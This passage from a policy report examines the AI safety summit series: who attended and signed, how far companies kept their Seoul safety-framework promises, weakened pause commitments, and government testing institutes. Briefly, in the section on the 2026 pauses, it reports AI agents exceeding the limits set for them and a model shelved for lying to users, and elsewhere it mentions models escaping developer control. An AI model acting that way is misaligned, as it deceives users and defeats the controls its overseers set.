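| **Bletchley Park, 2023** | 28, with the host | 28 | 40 industry bodies, including 34 technology companies | None; nine backed the separate testing arrangement | 46 on the guest list | About 100 planned |
| **Seoul, 2024** | — | 10 at leaders' level and 27 at ministers' level, plus the EU | — | 16 at first, on a separate text | — | — |
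| **Paris, 2025** | Participants from over 100 countries | 58, plus the EU and the African Union Commission | — | One, on the French copy only | Six signed, on the French copy only | More than 1,000 |
| **New Delhi, 2026** | — | 89, plus the EU and a UN agency | — | International and Indian developers, on a separate text | — | About 300,000 reported |
| **Paris Call meeting, 2026** | Nine, and the US Treasury secretary | 6 | 7 | 10 | Four signed | About 50 |

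The Bletchley figures are the most complete because the UK government published its guest list the day before the summit. A ministerial statement to Parliament gives the number of governments that signed.

Matt Clifford, who led the preparations for Bletchley, gave a planning figure of "about 100 attendees", partly because the historic venue was small, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023). The guest list includes 120 organisations besides the British government (27 governments, 46 academic and civil society bodies, 40 industry bodies and 7 international organisations). Either more people came than Clifford had planned, or some organisations had no one in the room.

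The New Delhi summit combined a conference with a public exhibition. Officials expected 250,000 people, according to Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026). The later figure of 300,000 covers the whole event, so it includes exhibition visitors as well as the ministers who negotiated the declaration. If it is based on registrations, it also includes people who never came, and if it is based on daily entries, it could count the same visitor five times. A fair comparison with Bletchley would include only the people in the closed sessions.

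The number of countries at a summit depends on how attendance is counted. The Paris Statement refers to participants from over 100 countries, but the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources wrote that Australia had joined "over 90 other countries". The larger figure may include countries whose researchers and executives attended but whose governments sent nobody.

### Settling the signature counts

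News outlets disagreed about how many countries signed the Paris Statement. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) gave 58, while AL24 News' *61 Countries Sign Declaration on AI at Paris Summit* (2025) gave 61 and attributed the figure to the Élysée.

The signatory lists support a count of 58 countries. The copy of the summit statement from the Prime Minister of Canada lists 58, followed by the European Union and the African Union Commission. In the French presidency's copy, *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (Élysée, 2025), the first 58 of the 73 numbered lines are for countries, but Estonia appears twice and Cambodia is missing. That leaves 57 different countries, and adding Cambodia gives 58. Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025) repeats this list, including the errors, so it does not independently confirm the count.

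The figure of 61 matches neither list. Counting the European Union and the African Union Commission as countries would give only 60. The Élysée's copy also lists the European Commission "and the 27 member states", but all 27 already appear by name, so adding them would count them twice.

The other lines in the Élysée's copy are for organisations. Seven are international bodies, such as UNESCO and the OECD. Six are research or civil society bodies, including the European consumer organisation BEUC and the Center for Democracy and Technology. The last two are a Latin American internet association and Hugging Face, the only individual company on the list. The Canadian copy omits all of these organisations except the two regional bodies.

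The New Delhi declaration gained signatories after the summit. The National (2026) put the first count at 86 countries and two international organisations, which together make up the 88 signatories that Fortune reported. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala then joined, and the Indian technology ministry announced a total of 91 on 24 February, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026).

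The copy from the Embassy of India, Belgrade lists 89 signatories: 87 countries, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. It includes Bangladesh but not Costa Rica or Guatemala, so it probably dates from between the two announcements. EnterpriseAM also gives 89, but as the number of countries in the final total of 91. A total of 92 would need one more signatory, and *The world adopted the New Delhi AI Declaration* (2026), in the Indian government's magazine New India Samachar, still gave 91 in the second half of March. The best figure is therefore 89 countries and two organisations.

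Fifty-one countries signed in both Paris and New Delhi, according to a comparison of the Canadian and Belgrade lists. Another 36 on the Belgrade list had not signed in Paris, including the United States, Britain, Russia, Iran and Saudi Arabia. Russia and Ukraine both endorsed the New Delhi text, as did Iran and Israel.

### China and the United States

Britain invited the Chinese government to Bletchley, along with Alibaba, Tencent, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation. China signed the Bletchley Declaration but was not part of the next day's arrangement on testing models. In Seoul, it signed neither of the governments' texts, although the Chinese company Zhipu.ai joined the company commitments. China then signed the summit texts in Paris and New Delhi. It was not among the reported participants at the Paris Call meeting, and no Chinese company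 signed the text from that meeting.

China has signed broad declarations more often than narrower texts on dangerous capabilities. The lists of signatories do not show whether it refused to sign the narrower texts or the hosts left it out.

The United States helped start the series. In June 2023, Sunak agreed with President Biden to host a summit on AI risks, according to Silicon UK's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), and Vice-President Kamala Harris attended it. LBC's *Global representatives gather for Rishi Sunak’s AI safety summit* reported that Biden signed an executive order shortly before the meeting to ensure that America "leads the way" on AI's promise and risks. The United States later signed in Seoul, refused to sign in Paris, and endorsed the declaration in New Delhi. Its Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the Paris Call meeting in November 2026, but the United States did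 not sign.

Under President Trump, then, the United States has taken part selectively but has not withdrawn.

Bletchley and New Delhi are the only two summits at which both the United States and China signed a declaration. Chatham House argues that many international efforts will fail without support from both countries. By that standard, the Seoul statement on biological weapons and loss of control, the most precise text governments produced, lacked crucial support because China did not sign it.

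### Companies: from guests to signatories

Half of the 40 industry bodies at Bletchley had their headquarters in the United States, according to UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023). The 40 consisted of 34 technology companies, 18 of which were larger, established firms, and six other bodies, including trade associations such as techUK. Executives could speak at the meeting, but only governments signed the declaration.

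Companies had a larger role before the Paris summit, when a working group on AI governance gave them a chance to influence the agenda. Seven technology companies joined the group, along with 29 states, six international organisations and ten civil society organisations. It met for seven months and tried to identify areas that needed rules, from technical standards to safety frameworks, according to its co-chairs (Singh and Verdier, in *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*).

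Technology companies also exhibited at the New Delhi summit. According to Chatham House, the event generated business and displayed products from India and partner countries, while its main day brought executives together with state representatives. A company could seek customers and discuss policy with those customers' governments in the same week.

Nine months later, companies signed the Paris Call alongside governments, and companies outnumber governments among its signatories. If the Élysée's list is right, Hugging Face had already signed the Paris Statement, as one company among dozens of states.

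Signing gives a company more influence than attending. A company attending as a guest can object to a sentence in a government declaration, but the governments can adopt the text anyway. If a joint text needs the company's signature, the company can refuse to sign until the drafters change the sentence. But signing also lets critics hold the company to a promise made in its own name, which they cannot do with a declaration that only governments signed.

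### The Global South, from a few seats to host

The governments invited to Bletchley included three from Africa (Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda), one from Latin America (Brazil) and several from Asia and the Middle East. The 28 signatories represented a majority of the world's population, as the British ministerial statement said, but China and India alone account for over a third of it, and most countries had no representative.

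At Seoul, the leaders who adopted the declaration came from the G7 countries, South Korea, Singapore and Australia. Governments from Africa and Latin America joined only the ministers' longer statement.

India co-chaired the Paris summit, and the signatories included seven African and four Latin American countries. Kenya, Nigeria, Morocco, Chile and India were among the nine founding members of the platform for public-interest AI. By late February 2026, 12 African countries and 12 from Latin America and the Caribbean had endorsed the New Delhi Declaration. Peru, for instance, was not on the Bletchley guest list and did not sign in Paris, but it endorsed the New Delhi Declaration.

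Wider participation was not continuous, however. Nigeria and South Africa, two of Africa's largest economies, signed in Paris but are not on the Belgrade list, and neither is the African Union Commission. Holding the summit in New Delhi also gave developing countries little say over frontier AI. Fortune reports that many of them had hoped for a way to stop a few American and Chinese companies from keeping most of the benefits, and left with mixed feelings.

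Developing countries largely disappeared from the list of signatories when dangerous capabilities returned to the agenda. Sierra Leone took part in the Paris Call meeting but did not sign, and of the governments that signed first, only Bahrain's is from outside Europe and North America. This may change because the Paris Call is open to new signatories, but governments that join later will be accepting a text that others wrote.

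### Civil society inside and outside the room

Critics complained for weeks before Bletchley that neither the topics nor the guests represented everyone with a stake in AI, according to digiworrld's *Who’s going (and who’s not) to the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The British organisers replied that they wanted a small meeting of people who had "already done thinking in this area". The UK government (2023) also promised others "several opportunities" to contribute beforehand. These included a question-and-answer session on LinkedIn, and the UK government (2023) later published a summary of the consultation.

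The reply answers part of the complaint. A hundred people can have a more useful discussion than a thousand, and the guest list had more academic and civil society bodies than companies, including critics of the industry such as the AI Now Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League. But the 46 also included universities and the British government's own Advanced Research and Invention Agency, and they included no trade union. Choosing people who had already worked on frontier AI also favoured those who thought the host had picked the right subject. A union worried about automated dismissals could send its views in advance, but it was not there to object when ministers left the subject out.

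Anyone could visit the New Delhi summit, but Chatham House reported concerns that it sidelined civil society, and some groups planned to attend fringe events instead. The organisers said that opening the summit to the public had democratised it. They also involved the public through a campaign in which 250,946 people pledged within 24 hours to use AI responsibly, a world record according to New India Samachar.

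A pledge lets people make promises about their own behaviour, but it gives them no say over what developers do. The exhibition made the event more accessible, but it opened when the declaration was nearly finished, so most of the 300,000 visitors could not have affected the wording.

Four civil society groups signed the Paris Call: LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect and Ifri. They are research and safety organisations that know the subject well, but none represents workers or consumers. The list for the Paris Statement did include a consumer organisation.

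### A separate role for scientists

At Bletchley, nearly 30 governments agreed to set up a scientific network to monitor progress in AI, The Logic reported. The network's main product has been the International AI Safety Report, which reviews the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how to reduce them. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the founder of LawZero, chairs the report. His team produced an interim version for Seoul, a full report before Paris and a second edition before New Delhi.

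About 30 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD each nominate a representative to an expert advisory panel that comments on drafts of the report. Bengio and the independent experts who write the report decide what it contains. A government can therefore challenge a claim about biological weapons, but it cannot remove the claim for being inconvenient. Governments have more control over the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, where delegates approve each summary for policymakers line by line.

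Chatham House argues that scientist-led work of this kind can make disputes less political and build trust between rival countries. But the scientists do not recommend policies, so someone else has to use their findings to set risk thresholds.

Independence also makes a report easier for governments to disown, because they did not control it. The United States did not back the second edition, according to Chatham House. That does not weaken its evidence, but American officials will be less likely to use the report as the starting point for a rule.

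### Who attended the Paris Call meeting without signing

According to Arab 48's *مخاوف من فقدان السيطرة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026), the Paris Call meeting brought together leaders from France, Canada, Norway, the Netherlands, Finland, Japan, Britain, Bahrain and Sierra Leone. Bessent and officials from the United Nations and the OECD also took part. Britain, Japan, Sierra Leone and the United States were not among the first signatories.

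Britain's absence is surprising because its government started the summit series and has one of the leading state testing bodies. Libnanews reported that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered the expertise of the AI Security Institute, and Japan's prime minister also offered technical cooperation. Both governments seem willing to help with testing, but the reports do not explain why they did not sign.

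Arab 48 noted that the European Union had no official representative at the meeting. Its absence is notable because it makes AI law for three of the six signatory states (France, Finland and the Netherlands).

Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) lists the ten companies that signed: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Google, Meta, xAI and Amazon have not signed so far, though they have accepted other voluntary texts. All four were at Bletchley and joined the Seoul commitments, and Google, Meta and xAI had signed the White House accord six weeks earlier.

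Their absence weakens the Paris Call more than you would expect from the number of signatures. If Google skips a test that OpenAI has promised to run, OpenAI faces the same pressure as the careful developer in the earlier race example, and ten signatures from smaller companies would not relieve it.

Eight of the ten companies are based in countries whose governments did not sign. Four are American, and the others are Sakana AI in Japan, Synthesia in Britain, Black Forest Labs in Germany and Domyn in Italy. These eight companies have promised to follow standards from national authorities, but their own governments have not promised to provide any.

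### Plans for Geneva

The Swiss hosts of the 2027 summit have promised to involve more than governments and companies. At the opening of the UN Global Dialogue in July 2026, the Swiss minister Albert Rösti said that AI governance must put people at the centre and called for a "genuinely multi-stakeholder" process, in which civil society, researchers and companies take part alongside states (Swissinfo, *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance*, 2026). His government set out the broad outline of the summit in August 2026 (Swissinfo, *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit*, 2026).

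Chatham House had named Switzerland as one of the states that could build consensus, though it expected more from small meetings of experts than from large summits. Holding the Geneva summit alongside a UN event could help poorer countries attend, because their diplomats would already be in the city.

A developer that helps pay for a meeting about its own safety duties has a conflict of interest much like that of a company that pays its own auditor. The hosts could reduce this conflict by publishing what each sponsor gives and keeping sponsors out of decisions about speakers and the agenda.

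Rösti's promise will matter most if it covers the drafting as well as who is invited. If civil society groups in Geneva receive the draft when governments do, they can object before it is final.

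## Whether companies kept their summit promises

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies made in Seoul in 2024, set a deadline for publishing a safety framework, so outsiders could check at least that part. But a company could meet the deadline with a framework too vague to guide any decision, or publish a good one and then ignore it. Suppose one company writes that it will test for biological risks "where appropriate", while another names the test, sets a threshold of 40% and says it will hold back any model that scores higher. The second framework is much better, but neither shows whether the company tested the model it released.

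The audits provide much stronger evidence of what companies wrote than of whether they followed it. Anyone can count the documents, though judging their quality takes expertise and some opinion. Checking whether a company follows its own framework usually requires access to its records, and the Seoul text gave nobody that right.

### Who published a framework

Signatories had until the opening of the Paris summit on 10 February 2025 to publish their safety frameworks. METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, tracks which companies have published one. An early copy of its *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from about the time of the deadline, lists eleven companies, though xAI's framework was still a draft. NVIDIA published one later, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) put the total at twelve in December 2025. By then the number of signatories had risen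 to twenty.

Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* that the remaining eight had all failed to honour their commitment. This is a little harsh on IBM, which had summarised its existing AI governance but without a framework for severe risks, and on Samsung, which had published a safety framework for AI that runs on its devices, according to a later copy of METR's list. The other six had published nothing of the kind: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and Zhipu AI.

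The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had no published framework in June 2026, sixteen months after the deadline. The institute did not examine the other six companies that lacked one in December, so the total may have risen slightly since then, but twelve out of twenty is the best available figure.

Mistral's case is awkward because its home country, France, hosted the summit that served as the deadline. Mistral has also signed the European Union's code of practice, which requires signatories to give the EU's AI Office a framework, so officials may have seen a document that the public has not. That would help with regulation but would not keep the Seoul promise, which was to publish. Mistral later signed the Paris Call, which has no deadline.

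Both sides of the argument about leadership would have expected nearly every signatory to publish a framework, but 40% did not. These included all three Chinese signatories, two American companies, and one of the two signatories each from the United Arab Emirates and South Korea. Chinese developers also seem to disclose less in general. Zhang and colleagues cite a survey by Concordia AI in which only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published results from risk evaluations.

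### What the frameworks commit companies to do

The count of twelve also overstates compliance, because some of the documents lack things the companies had promised to include. In Seoul they agreed to set thresholds for severe risk and to stop if they could not keep a model below them. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks, conditions for halting a release in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight. Only six companies appear on all three of its lists: Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. So 30% of the signatories had published a document with the main features they had agreed to.

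While METR recorded whether a framework contained each feature, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at the non-profit SaferAI tried to measure how fully frameworks covered each one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* uses 65 weighted criteria based on risk management practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them (which includes setting thresholds), treating them, and governing the process. A company scored 0% on a criterion its framework did not mention, 50% for decent information with important gaps, and 100% for meeting the highest standard. A firm promise earned more than a phrase like "we may consider". Two researchers did the initial scoring, and two others checked it for consistency.

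| Company | Overall score from Stelling and colleagues | What the framework has conditions for halting, according to METR | Grade for safety frameworks from the Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | Release and development | B− |
| OpenAI | 33% | Release and development | C+ |
| G42 | 24% | Release and development | — |
| Meta | 21% | Release and development | C− |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | Release and development | C |
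| Microsoft | 18% | Release and development | — |
| Amazon | 18% | Release | — |
| xAI | 16% | Release | D |
| NVIDIA | 16% | Development | — |
| Magic | 11% | Development | — |
| Naver | 10% | Release | — |
| Cohere | 8% | Neither | — |

The median score was 18%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best clause any rival had written on each criterion. They report 51% in their summary and 54% in their detailed results. Either way, a company with the median score could roughly triple it by using wording that already exists, so the low scores are partly a matter of choice. They also reflect a demanding standard, since even the best existing clauses combined earned only about half the available marks. The researchers call the standard aspirational and accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field.

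Their most useful finding is that most companies use vague phrases such as "as appropriate" about important actions, including pausing development, and often don't make clear who has the final decision. Many set a threshold at "meaningful uplift" to an attacker without defining "meaningful", which the ministers in Seoul had also left undefined. xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks were "material and unjustifiable". With wording this vague, a company could respond to a test result in almost any way and still claim to have followed its framework.

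Few companies set numerical limits. xAI set a limit for misuse at more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but did not say how likely such harm would have to be before it stopped. No company scored above 10% for setting a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum rate at which users could get round them. The invented company that released its model because a filter cut the novices' score to 30% was more precise than any of the real ones. This counts against the argument that companies should lead because their technical knowledge lets them write exact rules. They may have the knowledge, but few have used it to write rules that bind them.

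Internal checks were also weak. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors, and only Anthropic documented anything like a senior risk officer. The internal checking team and board committee in the White House accord of September 2026 specifically address this weakness.

The scores cover documents, not behaviour, so a careful company that writes little down will score worse than a careless one with a good drafter. The criteria also reward a company for having a threshold, even one set far too high. SaferAI helped to write G42's framework, which came third, and the researchers disclose this. SaferAI has since signed the Paris Call alongside Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft and OpenAI, four companies on its list. That cannot have influenced scores from the year before, but in future SaferAI will be auditing its co-signatories. It could also press for the Paris Call's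 common framework to include measurable thresholds.

### A comparison with the White House commitments of 2023

Companies had made an earlier set of promises to President Biden's White House. Seven signed eight commitments in July 2023, eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The promises included red-teaming, protecting model weights, marking AI-generated content and researching risks to society.

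In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on their wording. A company got a point only for evidence it had published itself by the end of 2024, so leaks and press reports did not count. The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, or 25 points out of 30, and Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

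Companies scored worst on securing model weights, with an average of 17% and zeros for eleven of the sixteen. Good security is expensive, but the low scores may not show that companies neglect expensive promises. Companies also have good reasons not to describe their defences in public, and some of the signatories barely develop models of their own. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, so a company that scored zero may have taken security measures without disclosing them.

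Wang and colleagues assessed whether there was enough public evidence that a company had done what it said, while SaferAI compared companies' frameworks with the standards of the nuclear and aviation industries. OpenAI's scores of 83% from Wang and colleagues and 33% from SaferAI therefore do not show that it kept its promises to the White House better than those it made in Seoul. In both studies, vague wording and missing evidence made it hard to establish whether a company had kept its promises. Wang and colleagues recommend precise promises aimed at particular kinds of company, with a public report on progress after, for example, six months.

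### Following the framework

The Future of Life Institute's index comes closest to an audit of the companies' conduct. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public evidence and a questionnaire that five of the companies answered. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

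These overall grades cover much more than the Seoul promises, including user privacy and military work. The institute also campaigns on AI, and one of its indicators is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It assessed safety frameworks using SaferAI's criteria and some of SaferAI's evidence, so agreement between the two audits only partly confirms the first. Even so, Z.ai, which signed in Seoul, got the same D− as Alibaba Cloud, which did not, and neither has published a framework.

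The Future of Life Institute recorded Anthropic's and Meta's frameworks as substantially implemented, and those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as still in progress two years after the Seoul summit. Anthropic's entry is based on the company's own answer to a questionnaire, and the institute says it cannot independently verify such claims.

Outsiders can sometimes detect when a company breaks a promise to publish something. xAI committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results, but released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. Stelling and colleagues also note that xAI's draft framework had specific capability thresholds, and that Grok 4 exceeded the ones for cyberattacks. The final version, published in August 2025, no longer contained them. xAI may have had other reasons for the change,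 but a threshold does little to constrain a company that can remove it after its model exceeds it.

Google had a similar dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro. It made the model available to the public in March 2025 and published the first model card about three weeks later. In August, Time reported that 60 British parliamentarians had signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was fulfilling them. It had earlier described the first release as experimental.

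The commitments require a company to assess risks before release and to be open about how it does so, but they set no date for publishing the results, so they do not settle whether Google kept its promise. Google could have finished every test in March and written them up in April. During those three weeks, outsiders could not have told this apart from a company releasing first and testing afterwards. The "experimental" label is a further problem, because it does not make a publicly available model any less risky.

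### Access for outside testers

An earlier dispute concerned the promise of pre-release testing that governments and companies made at Bletchley. In April 2024 Politico reported that, of the leading developers, only Google DeepMind had given the British institute anything close to pre-release access. Jack Clark of Anthropic told Politico that such testing was a good idea but very difficult to carry out. Later that year, Anthropic and OpenAI both let the British and American institutes test new models before release.

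The Bletchley statement was so vague about access that it is hard to say that anyone broke a promise. A company that grants access voluntarily can also withdraw it, as Anthropic did in 2026 with Claude Mythos 5.1.

Paid private testers have partly filled the gap. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that almost no company had a truly independent review of its safety tests. They thought payments from developers, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, made outside testers less independent.

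The timing of outside testing is also a problem. Only OpenAI disclosed when this testing took place relative to use by its own staff, and it said that outsiders finished only after a period of "broad internal use". A model can do harm before its public launch, for example by attacking another company's computers, and a test that ends just before launch comes too late to prevent that.

### The promise to stop

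The Seoul promise that could cost a company most is to hold back a model that remains too dangerous. It comes from Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company developed with METR and first published in September 2023. The basic idea, later known as an "if-then commitment", is that if a model has a certain dangerous capability, certain safeguards must be in place. Anthropic said it would pause training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. Eight months after the policy was published, the signatories in Seoul adopted much the same structure.

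The "if-then" part had some effect. Zhang and colleagues describe how, in May 2025, Anthropic could not clearly rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, had reached one of the policy's thresholds, so it added stronger protections before launch. This was less burdensome than pausing, but the company took on extra work because of a rule it had written earlier.

Version 2.2 of the policy, from the same month, still committed Anthropic to pause training if necessary. But Anthropic had already written into it that the company "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer built equally dangerous models without equivalent safeguards, reasoning that its own model would then add little risk. Stelling and colleagues gave the pause provisions in this version 50%, the highest score for that criterion, tied with OpenAI, Meta and xAI.

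Version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety policy, published in February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause if safety measures were inadequate. The Future of Life Institute describes its replacement as a promise to consider a pause, depending on what competitors are doing. Anthropic attributed the change to a collective action problem, in which the least careful developers would set the pace if the careful ones stopped.

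Zhang and colleagues report that METR's policy director, whose organisation had helped create the original policy, called the change further evidence that society was not prepared for catastrophic risks from AI. He worried that without fixed thresholds there could be a "frog-boiling effect", in which danger grows too gradually for any single step to make people act. One expert on the Future of Life Institute's panel thought Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks throughout the industry.

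Anthropic's reasoning fits the earlier example of two developers. It works best for dangers where a second model adds little. If a rival's chatbot already explains how to make a pathogen, withholding a second chatbot that can do the same protects few people. The reasoning works less well for a model that might escape its developer's control, because a rival's reckless model does not make such an escape any less harmful, and two such models are more dangerous than one. A company then has a reason to stop regardless of what its competitors do.

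It is also unclear whether the change broke the Seoul promise. The commitments allow companies to revise their approach if they explain why, and Anthropic did explain. But the promise not to develop or deploy a model with intolerable risks has no exception for a company whose rivals are less careful. Anthropic could answer that it has never developed such a model, in which case it has weakened its policy without breaching the commitment. That claim would be very difficult to disprove, since the company decides which risks are intolerable.

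Other companies moved in the same direction. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that OpenAI's revised framework left room to adjust its requirements in response to competitors. They thought Google DeepMind had in effect cancelled its earlier pause commitments, and that Meta had weakened its own. Axios concluded from the report that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had created a durable replacement, as one would expect from the argument about enforcement. During the same period, as legal deadlines in the United States and Europe approached, five companies published fuller versions of the frameworks that laws would soon require, while loosening the promise that could be most expensive to keep.

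A promise to pause only if others do still has some value if each developer can see what the others are doing. By mid-2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had each endorsed the option to slow or pause frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind had said he would support a pause. But these offers depended on companies in several countries, including China, stopping at the same time under conditions everyone could verify. The Future of Life Institute points out that none of the companies said what would trigger the pause, what would end it or who would judge, and none offered to pause first.

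Frequent revisions to company frameworks make it harder to track whether promises were kept. METR's *Published company policies* lists four versions of Anthropic's framework between February and May 2026, followed by a fifth, version 3.4. SaferAI's audit covered version 2.2 and was out of date within about two months. Stelling and colleagues ask companies to publish a log of changes with reasons, because without one outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible correction from a weaker promise.

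### The pauses of 2026

Later in 2026, the companies did hold back. OpenAI paused some of its training in August and September, after incidents in which its AI agents exceeded the limits set for them. It then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that was good at lying to users, and Anthropic postponed its next main training run.

These decisions are the best evidence for voluntary restraint since the summits began. No law required them, and delaying a model can cost a leading developer a great deal of revenue. OpenAI could have released Astra with a warning but held it back, which shows that companies do not always put speed first, contrary to a simple reading of the race example. Nine months after dropping its commitment to pause, Anthropic postponed its training run, which shows that a company with a weaker written promise can still act cautiously.

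They are weaker evidence that companies keep their commitments. In December 2025 METR listed three kinds of risk in OpenAI's framework: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. Lying to users was not on the list. Unless OpenAI had since added it, the company seems to have shelved Astra on its own judgement rather than under a published threshold. The decision may well have been right, but nobody could have predicted it from the framework, and a new chief executive, or the same one when sales are weaker, could decide differently.

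The companies' motives are also hard to establish. Even a company that cared only about profit might have shelved a model that lies to customers, because such a model is a bad product as well as a dangerous one. A delayed training run could reflect safety concerns, a shortage of chips or a wish to look responsible while legislators are paying attention. An outside evaluator with access to the test results and the internal discussion could tell these explanations apart, but a reader can't do so from the announcement alone.

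The public also hears about the models that companies hold back, but rarely about worrying test results that a company decided to accept. Suppose a developer announces that it stopped two models in a year. Those may have been the only two with serious problems, or there may have been ten, of which it released eight. The Seoul commitments give outsiders no way to learn how many models had serious problems.

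In June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5, and within days the US Commerce Department ordered the model suspended on national security grounds. The government lifted its restrictions on 30 June, and users regained access the next day, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*. Anthropic had already judged Fable 5 safe enough to release, so no voluntary commitment would have stopped the release. The public could not easily check the government's reasons for the suspension.

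## What governments delivered: testing institutes, risk thresholds and laws

Governments made promises at the summits too, though most had no deadline. The table compares the main promises with what had happened by early December 2026.

| Promise | Where governments made it | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Build public expertise in testing models | Bletchley Declaration | British and American institutes within days, and others later; the American one has stopped publishing its results |
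| Help to test new models before release | Bletchley testing arrangement | Tests of many leading models, but only with the developers' consent |
| Link the safety institutes | Seoul Declaration | A working network, under a new name |
| Propose thresholds for severe risk before the French summit | Seoul Ministerial Statement | No agreed thresholds |
| Set up frameworks for managing frontier risks | Seoul Ministerial Statement | Binding laws in the EU and three American states, but none in Britain or at US federal level |

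### The British and American institutes

Britain relaunched its Frontier AI Taskforce, which had an initial budget of £100 million, as the AI Safety Institute during the Bletchley summit. The United States created its own institute the same month, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Neither government needed a new law to do this, so both could act quickly, but without a law, neither institute could compel a company to do anything. The British institute still had no statutory powers in September 2025, according to City AM's *Kendall faces tough test to rescue UK's broken AI policy*. The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reported that the institute was still relying on voluntary agreements with developers in October 2026.

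Both institutes have changed their names and their remits. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Ministers said it would concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and serious crime, and observers expected it to do less on bias. In July 2026 the institute moved into a new department under the prime minister. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said standards would no longer hold innovators back, but FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* found that the centre's main work was much the same.

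The American centre's new director, a former Anthropic researcher, lost the job within days of starting in April 2026. In June, White House officials told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models while they carried out a new executive order, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story in Hindustan Times. They also made it withdraw an announcement that it would work with Microsoft, Google and xAI. In October the centre got its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reported.

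By November CAISSI had no permanent leader, and the White House had asked CAISSI officials to report to it informally, two former officials told the Associated Press (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*). CAISSI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, although most of the leading developers are American. Some people think being closer to the president could bring it more money and attention. Critics fear that officials will soften its findings to please the industry. Even if they don't, keeping its assessments secret means that they can inform the White House but can't help the Kenyan government or a hospital choosing a model.

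OpenAI has lobbied to protect the centre, which tests its models, and to give it more resources. The company may sincerely want good testing. It may also prefer staff it has worked with for years to the national security officials who might replace them and could be quicker to delay a launch.

The other promise about institutes was to link them, and it has survived the changes in Washington. The network that leaders agreed to form in Seoul includes bodies from Europe, North America, Asia and Australia. Kenya is its only African member, and China does not belong. In July 2025 members ran a joint exercise on testing AI agents that covered leaks of sensitive information and cybersecurity. That December they dropped "safety" from the network's name, and Britain became its coordinator. Members' resources vary widely. Canada has budgeted C$50 million over five years and Australia about A$30 million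 over four, while Japan's institute has around 23 staff. Most members could more easily repeat a test designed by Britain than design their own.

### What state testers found

A test of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shows what a state institute can do with good access. Henry de Zoete, the director of the British institute, told a parliamentary committee that it had examined the model before the model's release in September 2026. OpenAI's filters against cyber misuse were off, so this was the kind of test the Seoul ministers had asked for, on a model without its protections.

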